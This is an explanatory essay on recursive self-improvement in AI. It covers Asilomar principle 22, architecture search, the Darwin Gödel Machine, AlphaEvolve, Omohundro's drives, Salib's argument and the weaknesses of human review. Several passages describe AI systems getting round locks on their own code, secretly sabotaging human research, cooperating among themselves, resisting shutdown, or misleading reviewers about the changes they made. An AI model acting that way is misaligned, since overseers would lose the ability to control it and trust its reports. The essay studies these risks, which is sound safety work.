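Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal for a counter, Principle 22 does not specify what to measure or the number at which the system should stop. It also does not assign anyone to check, or require a laboratory that built a system of the kind it describes to report it. Principle 22 is not an alarm condition, because it describes a kind of system rather than an event that someone could observe.

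The lack of an inspector partly reflects how loosely the profession is organized. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the principles, told Gizmodo that the conference was setting standards in a field with "no cohesive identity". In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he contrasted AI with law and medicine, which have clear professional boundaries and codes of ethics. Anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer, so no professional body could discipline a member for ignoring principle 22.

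The guests would have had trouble agreeing on a number. They ranged from people who expected a sudden takeoff to people who thought the whole subject was a distraction, and almost any figure would probably have lost the support of more than a tenth of them. In an explanation that Inverse quoted, the institute called the list "by no means comprehensive" and "certainly open to differing interpretations".

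### The 1975 rules on recombinant DNA

Asilomar was already famous for a meeting of biologists, whose history *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) retells. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried about the hazards, and in 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments until people understood them better. Researchers observed it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar to decide how the work could resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

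The guidelines required stricter containment where the supposed risk was higher. The biologist Sydney Brenner gave an example in a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on the Slate Star Codex article. DNA from the malaria parasite needed higher containment than DNA from *Tetrahymena*, a harmless single-celled pond organism. Brenner thought parts of the scheme were absurd. He wrote that, by the same logic, lion DNA would need stricter containment than DNA from a pet cat, because lions are much more dangerous to people.

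He may well have been right that the scale measured the wrong thing. But a biologist could look up what the guidelines required for a particular experiment, and a critic could point to a rule that made no sense. The word "strict" is too vague for either. The National Institutes of Health could also enforce the guidelines to some extent because it controlled the money, whereas AI companies pay for much of their own research.

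The comparison is a little unfair to the people who met in 2017. Biologists had already cloned recombinant DNA by 1973, so in 1975 they were writing rules for experiments they knew how to do, while in 2017 an AI capable of an intelligence explosion existed only in theory. Berg thought the 1975 meeting had succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Still, a graded rule would not have required a forecast of takeoff. Goertzel's three depths of self-modification could have served as a rough scale, with tighter controls on a program that rewrites its source code than on one that only learns on a fixed base. That scale would have had faults, but people could have found and corrected them.

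### California's resolutions and the 2023 letter

Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, told Techwire that advances in AI would shake the foundations of nearly every area of policy. His resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018), had 73 sponsors. The Assembly passed it on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against. The final text, the California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reprints the principles in full, cites the support of more than 1,200 AI researchers, and expresses the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values". The Future of Life Institute called the resolution a historic step but acknowledged that the principles were not enforceable.

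A second, almost identical resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0 in August 2023, but the Senate sent it to a committee and it went no further. By then, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed the principles, or 5,720 people in all. The resolution describes the others as leaders in government, industry and academia, which overstates their standing, because the institute invites any visitor to its website to sign. The website still shows a total of 5,720, so hardly anyone seems to have signed since.

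Neither vote shows that legislators had thought about self-improving AI. The Assembly committee's analysis of the 2023 resolution reprints principle 22, but the policies it then discusses concern facial recognition, number-plate readers and automated decisions. It also acknowledges that the resolution does not specifically address the risk of human extinction, which several heads of AI companies had warned about that May.

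The Future of Life Institute took a firmer line in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. As Blue and Hogan note, the letter referred to the Asilomar principles. It quoted principle 20, which says that advanced AI needs planning and care "commensurate" with its importance, rather than principle 22. Unlike principle 22, the letter set a rough threshold and a date by which people could see whether anyone had complied.

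### Self-regulation and secrecy

Blue and Hogan object that the people who develop a technology should not set the terms on which everyone else debates it. They see the invitation-only conference as a way to keep AI under industry control, and they find many of the principles vague. They overstate some of their case. They put attendance at more than 1,000, several times the number on the organisers' list, and they say that much of the programme dealt with ways round regulation. The published programme included a session on updating laws and treaties, with speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. But their main complaint fits principle 22 well, because a company that builds a self-improving system decides for itself whether the principle applies and what counts as strict.

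The organisers wanted to find out what vision of AI the field shared, "should it exist", which was a more modest aim than regulation. One of the principles also calls for exchanges between researchers and policymakers. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a law, but it is less reassuring if the principles are the only safeguard. Although he signed them, Lin warned of "a rough ride" if norms became the main line of defence.

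Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and had attended the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, refused to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) pointed out that the principles provide for explanations only when AI causes harm or helps decide a court case. He wanted developers to tell the public what every advanced AI system is for and how it works. Without that, he argued, people would have to trust a technological elite to interpret the principles reasonably.

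Some people replied that publishing the methods would help criminals build dangerous AI. Hibbard answered that data matters more than algorithms, and that governments could detect large AI projects by their use of processors and electricity. His answer is weaker for self-improving AI, where a method that worked might be the most dangerous thing to publish. But he asked for disclosure of both purpose and method, and a developer could reveal a system's purpose while keeping its method secret. Principle 22 applies only to systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves, so an outsider would first need to know the system's purpose.

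## The first systems described as AI that designs AI, and what the warnings left unclear

Two months before the Asilomar meeting, two researchers at Google described a neural network that designed other neural networks. The company later presented the work to the public in words that could have come from one of the early warnings. Few people were alarmed, and they were right not to be. But the reason is hard to find in the warnings themselves, because they described very different events in much the same words.

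### How one network designed another

A neural network is made of layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the network gives good answers. Training does not change the architecture, which is the kind, size and wiring of the layers. People chose the architecture by experience and experiment. "We do it by intuition," said Quoc Le, one of the two researchers, in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

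Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, gave part of this job to a small network they called the controller. To design a network that recognises pictures, it went through these steps:

1. The controller describes a "child" network one choice at a time. For each layer it picks the height and width of the filters, which scan the picture for patterns, from the values 1, 3, 5 and 7. It picks the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and chooses which earlier layers to connect.
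2. The system builds the child and trains it on 45,000 small labelled pictures.
3. The system tests the child on 5,000 other pictures. The reward is the child's accuracy cubed, so a child that gets 90 per cent right earns about 0.73.
4. The system adjusts the controller to make choices that earned an above-average reward more likely, and the next round begins.

The adjustment in the last step follows a simple rule:

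*change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P*

*θ* stands for the controller's adjustable numbers, *R* for the reward, *b* for a running average of earlier results, and *P* for the probability the controller had given to this design. The last term is the direction of change in *θ* that makes the design more likely. If the average is 0.70, a reward of 0.73 pushes the controller slightly towards similar designs, and a reward of 0.60 pushes it away from them.

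Google trained 800 candidate networks at a time on 800 graphics processors and tried 12,800 designs. That was a tiny sample of the possible designs, since the filter choices alone allow 64 versions of each layer, or about 69 billion versions of a six-layer network. Zoph and Le then tuned the training settings of the best design themselves and trained it fully. It got 3.65 per cent of the test pictures wrong, compared with 3.74 per cent for the best earlier network of a similar kind, although a deeper network designed by people had reached 3.46 per cent.

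The controller did better with language. It designed a new cell, the repeating unit of a network that predicts the next word in a text. The cell scored 62.4 on perplexity, a measure of how poorly the network predicts that word, beating the previous record by 3.6 points. The design multiplied two signals where experts normally would not have. Le and Zoph noted in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (2017) that human designers had recently suggested a simpler form of the same idea.

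A second version searched only for a small block of layers, which people then stacked into a full network. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that this search took four days on 500 processors, compared with 28 days on 800 processors for the first. The total fell from 22,400 processor-days to 2,000 (the paper labels both figures as hours), though the newer processors were also faster. The resulting network classified 82.7 per cent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a much larger and harder test. It was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best published human design and needed 28 per cent less computation.

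### How Google, the press and AI-risk writers described it

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the project, AutoML, at a conference in May 2017. In *Making AI work for everyone*, he wrote that it showed "it's possible for neural nets to design neural nets". He presented this mainly as a way to help non-experts, and hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers could do what a few people with doctorates could do then. He also told MIT Technology Review that the work could accelerate the whole field, which is closer to Good's argument. Le and Zoph laughed when the magazine asked whether they were about to put themselves out of a job.

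Others in the field saw the need for computing power as the main obstacle to AI that designs AI. MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) reported in January that Yoshua Bengio, who had explored the idea in the 1990s, found it exciting but thought it still needed too much computing power to replace even part of the experts' work.

Some reporters went much further than the researchers. Futurism's *Google's AutoML* (2017) repeated a joke by Pichai's team about "AI inception" and wrote of AI systems creating better AI systems. The Next Web's *Google's AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers* (2017) called AutoML a "self-replicating master", although AutoML had not copied itself. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AutoML AI Won't Destroy The World (Yet)* explained the idea of a hard takeoff and suggested "self-optimizing" as a better description,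 but that is also misleading because the controller was optimising other networks. A *New York Times* article, which the University of California research centre CITRIS excerpts in *Building AI that can build AI*, was better worded, saying that the technology might "partly" take people out of building AI.

The announcement seems to have drawn little attention from AI-risk writers. Gunnar_Zarncke (2017) posted a link to Google's explanation on LessWrong in June, and the page shows no comments. One post is weak evidence of what the forum's members thought, but they had reason to be unimpressed. When Yudkowsky replied to Chollet for MIRI that December, the two were arguing about a seed AI that was already slightly better than people at general problem-solving.

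Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining a superhuman machine Vinge had doubted, drew a different lesson from how AI was developing in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He described recursive improvement spread across many AI tools and services, whereas the older picture was of a single agent improving itself in ways nobody else could see. On his account, AutoML would be an early example of such a service, and no single program would have to become a seed AI.

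### Why the words fit and the meaning did not

Hawking had said in 2015 that the threshold would come when an AI became better than people at designing AI. The controller's design had beaten every published human design at one narrow task, predicting words in a standard collection of text. In his 1958 lecture, Good had required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. Chalmers's argument starts with a machine that can make a slightly more capable machine. Someone who compared Google's announcement with these three statements could reasonably have concluded that the system met them all.

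In each case, however, the argument depends on the new machine taking over the design work. A network that only classifies images cannot design anything, so the process stopped after one step. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky calls this "non-recursive optimization", in which one part of a system improves a different part.

The controller improved during a search by learning which choices tended to score well. But it could not add a new kind of layer to the menu, choose a more useful problem or change how the system scored its designs. People made those decisions, which produced most of the progress between the first search and the second. Zoph and colleagues designed a better menu and found that picking from it at random worked only slightly worse than using the trained controller. They took this as a sign that they had built the menu well. It also suggests that the controller contributed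 less than the headlines implied.

The controller was itself built from LSTM cells, a standard kind that the new cell had just outperformed at predicting words. Someone could have fed this result back into the system by building the next controller from the new cell. That controller might have searched a little better, but it would still have been choosing from options that people had written.

### Six things that "AI improving AI" can mean

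The early statements ran together at least six kinds of improvement:

- **Learning:** a program gains knowledge by a method that stays the same, as Samuel's draughts program did.
- **Tuning:** software looks for the best settings or designs within a range that people have fixed. Architecture search belongs here.
- **Editing its own code:** a program rewrites the instructions it runs on, whether or not it works better afterwards.
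- **Designing a successor:** a system produces another system that can replace it, including as a designer.
- **Speeding up human researchers:** people still direct the work, but AI lets them finish parts of it sooner.
- **Doing the whole of AI research:** AI systems choose the questions, invent the methods, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

A warning triggered by machine learning would have come in 1959, and one triggered by automated tuning would have come by 2016 at the latest. AI that does all of AI research is much closer to what Hawking seems to have feared, but a warning at that point might come too late. Good's two-sentence argument is about a machine designing its successor, while Yudkowsky's seed AI edits its own code and relies on human researchers for years.

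Researchers still divide the subject in different ways. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sorts changes by how far their effects reach. A system may revise its work within a single task without keeping the revision, carry an update into later tasks, or change the procedure that produces and approves future updates. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems may also improve one another without anyone rewriting a program, either by generating data or by dividing up work and specialising. These routes received little attention in the early warnings.

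### Yampolskiy's three levels

In 2015, Yampolskiy avoided some of this confusion by classifying changes according to what they achieve. At the lowest level, self-modification, a program alters its code but performs no better, as when a computer virus changes its code to disguise itself.

At Yampolskiy's second level, weak self-improvement, the program performs better but its basic method stays the same. He expected the easy gains to come first and later ones to be smaller and rarer. Only a system at his highest level, *recursive* self-improvement, could replace its original method with a completely different one, and do so more than once, with each version better at improving the next. He knew of no working example in 2015. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies his levels to newer systems. It places architecture search at the weak level and finds that no deployed system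 has convincingly reached the highest.

The levels usefully separate access to code from the ability to use it well, but they are less helpful for a system that gets slightly better at improving itself and then stalls, as Eurisko did. Yampolskiy partly allowed for this by also counting how many fundamental improvements a system can make. A system that makes only one is the most trivial case, and he left open whether any system could make an infinite number.

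He also distinguished direct improvement, where the system makes all the changes itself, from indirect improvement, where it works with people or other AI systems. He doubted that human scientists with better software counted as self-improving, because the scientists stayed the same. This is a narrow view of the "self", since a laboratory's staff and software may together form a self-improving loop.

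### A compiler, an evolutionary algorithm and a coding assistant

An optimising compiler that runs on its own source code literally edits its own code and builds its successor, a new version of itself. But it gains no new ways to save time, so its improvements soon run out and it stays at Yampolskiy's weak level.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, changes some of them at random, and discards the ones that score badly. Google's researchers also used this method to design networks for recognising pictures. Google's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) reports that they got the best results when they supplied sophisticated building blocks and good starting conditions themselves. This is both tuning and weak self-improvement, because the networks improved from one generation to the next but the rules for changing and scoring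 them did not.

A coding assistant is harder to classify. It speeds up human researchers, which on Yampolskiy's terms is at most indirect improvement. Suppose that writing code takes 20 days of a 100-day research project. An assistant that doubles the speed of coding saves 10 days, and even a perfect one could save only 20 unless it also helped with the other 80 days of work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that AI doing a larger share of the work does not by itself demonstrate sustained recursive improvement.

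### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that comes closer to the old descriptions. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help before making it. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so their system makes the change and tests the result.

It starts with one coding agent, a program that allows a language model to carry out programming tasks on its own. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

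1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had gained better editing tools, ways of managing long texts, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

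Zhang and colleagues argue that this is recursive because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. They call this a key assumption and have some evidence for it. When the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them, the results were worse, which suggests that the later agents were better at making agents.

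The loop could not change the language model inside the agents, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The agents found better ways to use a model that Anthropic had trained, but they could not train a better one. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to general ability. Yampolskiy had pointed out that a change which helps with one task may hurt with another, and Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench tasks had probably appeared in language models' training data. Memorised answers alone would not explain the rise in scores, since the first and last agents used the same model. The system therefore lies between Yampolskiy's weak and recursive levels, and nobody knows how far it could go if it could also change the fixed parts.

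Some related systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. This measures recursive improvement more closely than the agent's own score does, because an agent that is a mediocre programmer might still produce excellent successors.

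### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It works like older evolutionary algorithms, but it uses a language model to rewrite the better programs in the population instead of changing them at random. A separate evaluator scores each result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, so a person still decides what counts as better.

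Some of the programs AlphaEvolve improved were part of Google's own AI work. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to run one important calculation in Gemini, the company's main language model, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to a circuit for a forthcoming AI chip, which went into the design after checks that the circuit still worked. Google Cloud adds that AlphaEvolve's better way of scheduling tasks recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average.

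AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini had helped to speed up the training of Gemini. This feedback loop is slow, because a 1 per cent saving on a three-month training run is less than a day. Even if AlphaEvolve found another 1 per cent for each new model, training would take about 90 per cent as long after ten models. Shorter training also doesn't make a model better at finding the next saving, unless Google uses the time to train a more capable one.

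### What each early statement required

The table shows what each writer expected would improve and how capable the AI had to be. The last column applies their wording to Google's 2016 architecture search.

| Statement | What is improved | How able the AI must be | Did architecture search meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1949 | Automata, each more complex than its maker | Above a critical size | No, its networks could not build others |
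| Good, 1958 | The next machine | "Good enough" to design a better one | Only if a better word predictor counts as a better machine |
| Good, 1962 | A larger and more economical successor | About as intelligent as Newton, or more so | No |
| Good, 1965 | The next machine | Far beyond any person in every intellectual activity | No |
| Minsky, 1966 | The machine and its model of itself | A "genuine capacity for self-improvement" | No, the controller had no model of itself |
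| Solomonoff, 1985 | The research community and the price of computing | About as able as a human computer scientist | No |
| Vinge, 1993 | All technology, including minds | More intelligent than people | No |
| Yudkowsky on seed AI, 1999 to 2002 | The AI's own code and architecture | Modest at first, but able to understand parts of itself | No, the controller could not edit its own code |
| Schmidhuber, 2003 | Any part of the machine's software | Able to prove that a change is useful | No |
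| Yudkowsky, 2008 | The process that makes the improvements | Perhaps able to handle what a human mind handles, or less | No |
| Hawking, 2014 | The machine itself | At least a match for people | No |
| Musk, March 2015 | The machine's own software | A digital superintelligence | No |
| Hawking, October 2015 | The AI's own design | Better than people at designing AI | In words, for one narrow task |
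| Asilomar principle 22, 2017 | The system's quality, or the number of copies | No minimum, if its makers designed it for the purpose | Probably not |

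## Would the machine start improving itself, or would people tell it to?

People at Google started every search that the controller ran, and researchers started the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop. Some early warnings instead describe a machine that decides for itself to become more intelligent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the main argument for expecting this. Other writers expected people to start the process, and some did not say who would. Who starts the process affects who could stop it and how.

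### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro ran a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build a self-improving AI. In September 2007 he told a conference in San Francisco that any system that acts rationally "will want to self-improve", according to *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). His argument has four steps:

1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
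2. If the system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware.
3. Some of these changes would help it to achieve its goal better from then on.
4. The system will therefore look for such changes and make them, whatever its goal is and even if nobody programmed it to do so.

Omohundro (2008) emphasized the third step most. He argued that such changes bring huge benefits "because they last forever". The size of the benefit depends on how far into the future the system's goal extends. Suppose a chess program wins 100 games a day, and could stop playing for ten days to make a change that would let it win 101 a day. It would lose 1,000 wins during the break and need another 1,000 days to make them up. The change is worth making if the program's goal is to win as many games as possible over a century, but not if its task ends next week.

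The first step also needs support, because many AI systems do not pursue one goal consistently. Omohundro answered with the example of someone who prefers living in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. That person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would look for flaws like this in itself, remove them, and end up behaving like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. This may explain how a system that already improves itself would become more rational, but not why an inconsistent system that does not aim to improve itself would start.

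In a March 2008 talk, printed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro said he thought it hopeless to try to stop these systems from changing themselves. If developers locked a system out of its own code, it would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build other programs to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer of software and change only that.

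His reply works against a narrow aversion but is weaker against a broader goal. A machine that merely dislikes editing its code has a reason to find a way round the dislike, but one that wants people to decide how capable it becomes would gain nothing from such a workaround. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about the claim that AI systems will resist being switched off, arguing that respect for human preferences could conflict with self-preservation. Omohundro had accepted in 2007 that an explicit goal could override these drives, though it would somewhat hinder the system's other aims. The main difficulty is giving a machine such a goal reliably.

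Other critics denied that the argument applies to ordinary software. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of chess moves it searches. However much computing power it had, it would never consider rewriting itself, because that is not a chess move. The objection is right about chess programs but doesn't apply to a coding agent, whose possible actions include editing files and running commands. Even a coding agent, though, would need a reason to work on itself when nobody had asked it to.

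### A successor with other goals

Omohundro thought that improving itself would be risky for the machine. A change that slightly altered its goal would make it act against its present goal for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected the machine to study itself carefully before changing anything, but he did not think this caution would stop it from improving itself.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a machine might not want to improve itself. People fear that a more capable machine could have different goals and push them aside. A machine about to build a more capable successor has the same reason to fear it. Salib uses words such as "fear" to describe how the system would act, so his argument doesn't require it to have feelings.

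Salib argues that a machine might not be able to simply copy its goal into a successor, because the goal it learned may differ from the one its makers wrote down. He describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests and used up one key on each. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. In the same way, a machine rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might learn to cast the clips instead, which would produce more clips but without the bending that the first machine valued.

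Good suggested that a machine reluctant to design its replacement could improve itself instead. Salib thinks this would not remove the risk, because a machine that retrains itself may also end up with different goals.

What the machine does next depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and making a successor share its goals, which researchers call alignment. Salib works through all six possible orders. In three of them, the machine improves itself to the limit without pausing. He thinks a different order is by far the most likely, in which the machine first recognises the risk, then becomes able to improve itself, and learns alignment last. His evidence is that most people can understand the danger of a more capable machine, few can build one, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI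 reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

Yudkowsky and colleagues compared a self-improving AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. A machine that can predict the effects of changes to its code can likewise refuse those that would alter its goals and accept the rest. But they also thought an AI might have to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophe. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's goals, the chance of damage at some point would be about 63 per cent. The machine would need to predict the effects of changes extraordinarily well, or check its goals repeatedly as it went.

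The machine could also stick to changes that hardly affect its goals. Omohundro gave the example of a system that compresses its stored data to move it faster. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a fairly safe improvement, but he expects the machine would need to take many visible steps to get it, perhaps including building a chip factory. Renting more computers would be easier and attract less attention. Salib also warns that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. That is possible, but it seems a weaker reason to hold back.

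A third reply is that machines might take the risk for the same reasons people do. In a LessWrong discussion, *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, one contributor suggested that an AI might expect a rival company's AI to go ahead if it refused. Its training might also favour convenient beliefs, such as that its alignment methods probably work. Another comment describes a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all with goals their makers had not intended, refused to start an intelligence explosion because they did not expect to control the result. The exercise shows that refusing made sense to the participants, but it is poor evidence of what a real system would do.

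Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than companies, since there may be few of them at first and they could show one another their code. He also imagines them secretly sabotaging human research, for example by adding bugs to researchers' programs, so a machine that did not want a successor could still be dangerous.

Salib's objection is strongest against Omohundro, because it concerns what a machine would choose. It is much less reassuring if people make the choice. Salib acknowledges this, warning that people could push AI beyond human level themselves, or use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI. Such a system would not see its successor as a threat. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds similarly to the claim that an AI would have no incentive to improve itself, noting that someone might build a self-improving AI on purpose.

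### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power includes skilled effort from any source, and a project passes crossover when the system contributes more of that effort than people do. His account therefore doesn't require the machine to decide at some point to improve itself.

Suppose a company's researchers put 90 units of effort into each new version of an AI, and the first version adds 10 units of its own. The AI's share of the total effort then rises by ten percentage points with each later version. The last two columns give the rate of improvement if recalcitrance stays at 1, and if it starts at 1 and rises by 20 per cent with each version because the easy improvements run out. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not Bostrom's.

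| Version | People's effort | AI's effort | AI's share | Rate, constant recalcitrance | Rate, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% | 112.5 | 94 |
| 3 | 90 | 38.6 | 30% | 129 | 89 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 40% | 150 | 87 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 180 | 87 |
| 6 | 90 | 135 | 60% | 225 | 90 |

The company passes crossover between versions 5 and 6 without anyone having to decide to hand the work over. The managers decided five times to use a somewhat better tool for somewhat more of the work, and the fifth decision looked much like the first. The researchers are as busy as ever, so they may not feel that any work has been handed over.

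Crossover alone is a poor measure of speed. By version 6, improvement is more than twice as fast as at the start if recalcitrance is constant, but slower than at the start if recalcitrance rises. The AI's share of the work can also rise because people leave. If the company kept version 1 and cut its researchers' effort from 90 units to under 7, the AI would also be doing 60 per cent of the work, but progress would have collapsed.

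The percentage doesn't measure the AI's initiative either. People may still choose every task the AI works on when it contributes 60 per cent, and an AI that contributes 10 per cent might be doing so without permission.

Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book raised other doubts. In Bostrom's case for fast growth, as one reader summarises it in *Superintelligence 6*, people become interested in a project, their interest makes it large enough to drive most of its own improvement, and it then improves itself to superintelligence. The reader complains that Bostrom gives no figures for where that crossover point lies. Another reader sees no reason why the first program that is good at improving algorithms should also be an AI with aims in the wider world. People could run such a program on its own code without it wanting to be improved.

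### Who starts the process in each statement

The other early statements fall into three groups, with some awkward cases between them.

| Statement | Who starts the improvement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1958 and 1962 | People | They give the machine the job of designing a better one. |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | People | They pay for more machine researchers every year. |
| Vinge, 1993 | People, by accident | In his example, researchers adjust a program and get a superhuman mind. |
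| Yudkowsky on seed AI, 1999 to 2002 | People, then the AI | Programmers lead the work until the AI can continue without them. |
| Schmidhuber, 2003 | People, then the machine | The user picks the goal, and the machine approves each change by proving that it helps. |
| Omohundro, 2007 and 2008 | The AI | Improvement serves whatever goal it has. |
| Hawking, 2014 | The AI | He expected it to "re-design itself". |
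| Musk, March 2015 | The AI | He imagined it reprogramming itself around the clock. |
| Good, 1965 | Unclear | The machine "could design" better machines, perhaps on request. |
| Minsky, 1966 | Unclear | He wrote of a capacity for self-improvement, not a decision to use it. |
| Hawking, October 2015 | Unclear | The AI no longer needs human help, but people might still give the order. |
| Asilomar principle 22, 2017 | Unclear | People design the system, but either they or it could start each round. |

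Hawking's 2015 answer describes a machine that improves itself without human help, which is easy to misread as "without human instruction." The machine would do all the technical work, but it might do so because its owners told it to.

Omohundro's statement is the only one in the middle group that depends on the machine choosing to improve itself. Hawking worried in 2014 that machines would improve faster than people could evolve, and people would fall behind just as quickly if a company had ordered the improvement. Musk's fear of becoming a pet would be no less reasonable if a person had approved the improvement. For most of these writers, the danger was improvement beyond human control, and a machine acting on its own initiative was one way this could happen.

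### If people approve every step

There are still good reasons to care who starts the process. If each improvement needs a person's approval, that person can refuse, ask for more tests or wait. Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, has proposed requiring approval at each iteration. Human control also gives a government someone to regulate, since a law forbidding training runs can bind a company but can't usefully be applied to a machine. The precautions differ too. Developers worried that a machine will act on its own need to secure its computers and examine its goals, while developers worried that they will move too fast need rules about who may approve what.

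The case against is that approval may become nominal, with people signing off on changes they can neither understand nor realistically refuse. Competition is one cause. Suppose that two companies each need 13 weeks to produce a new AI, and one of them adds a two-week review. Over two years the first company produces eight new AIs and the careful one nearly seven, a gap it could probably tolerate. If automation then cuts the work to one week, the careful company produces about 35 new AIs in two years while its rival produces 104. The same two-week review now reduces the careful company's output by two-thirds, just when each new AI needs closer inspection.

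The number of changes is another cause. Spending ten minutes checking each of the million code changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined would take one person about 83 working years, or a thousand reviewers about a month. Ten reviewers could check one change in a hundred in that month, but if only one change were harmful, they would have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The company could use automatic tests for the rest, but most changes would then go through without human review, and the tests can catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

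Reviewers may also depend on the AI to explain what it has changed. The machine Good described in 1970 kept its position by giving its owners advice that sounded sensible, and an AI describing its own changes could persuade a busy reviewer in a similar way. Even an honest system might leave out an important detail.

Human approval works as a safeguard if the reviewers have the time and knowledge to find a fault, and if the company will accept the delay when they do. As changes come faster, reviewers are more likely to keep control over a few large decisions than over many small ones. People who could never read a million code changes can still decide whether to begin a three-month training run or how many computers an AI may use.

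If a reviewer approved a thousand changes in a row, the changes might all have been good, or the reviewer might have stopped checking them. The company's records would not show which. The company could find out by hiding a few deliberately harmful changes among the others and counting how many the reviewer caught.

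## The expectation that developers would guard self-improving AI

Reviewers can refuse an AI's changes to itself only while the system stays somewhere they can stop it. Several well-known writers assumed that it would, imagining that people close to building a self-improving AI would hide it or seal it off, or that a government would take it from them. In September 2026, OpenAI instead announced that it was working towards an automated AI researcher and hoped to have one by March 2028.

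Guarding an AI can mean that developers keep their work secret so that rivals cannot catch up, that they contain the system by cutting it off from the outside world so that it cannot do harm, or that a government takes control of the work. Each can happen without the others. A secret project, for example, might run on computers connected to the internet.

Only some of the people who described a guarded project were predicting one. Bostrom forecast what governments would do, Sam Altman proposed rules, and Max Tegmark told a story. A proposal that nobody adopts is not a failed prediction, but it still shows what its author thought a careful developer should do.

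### Secrecy to keep a lead

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool hid its best tools to stay ahead of its competitors. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave an example of why an AI project might do the same. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later reaches crossover in month 15, three months after the leader has finished. The leader could then disable the rival's project and make its own lead permanent. If the rival had copied the leader's methods, the gap might have been too small for the leader to do this.

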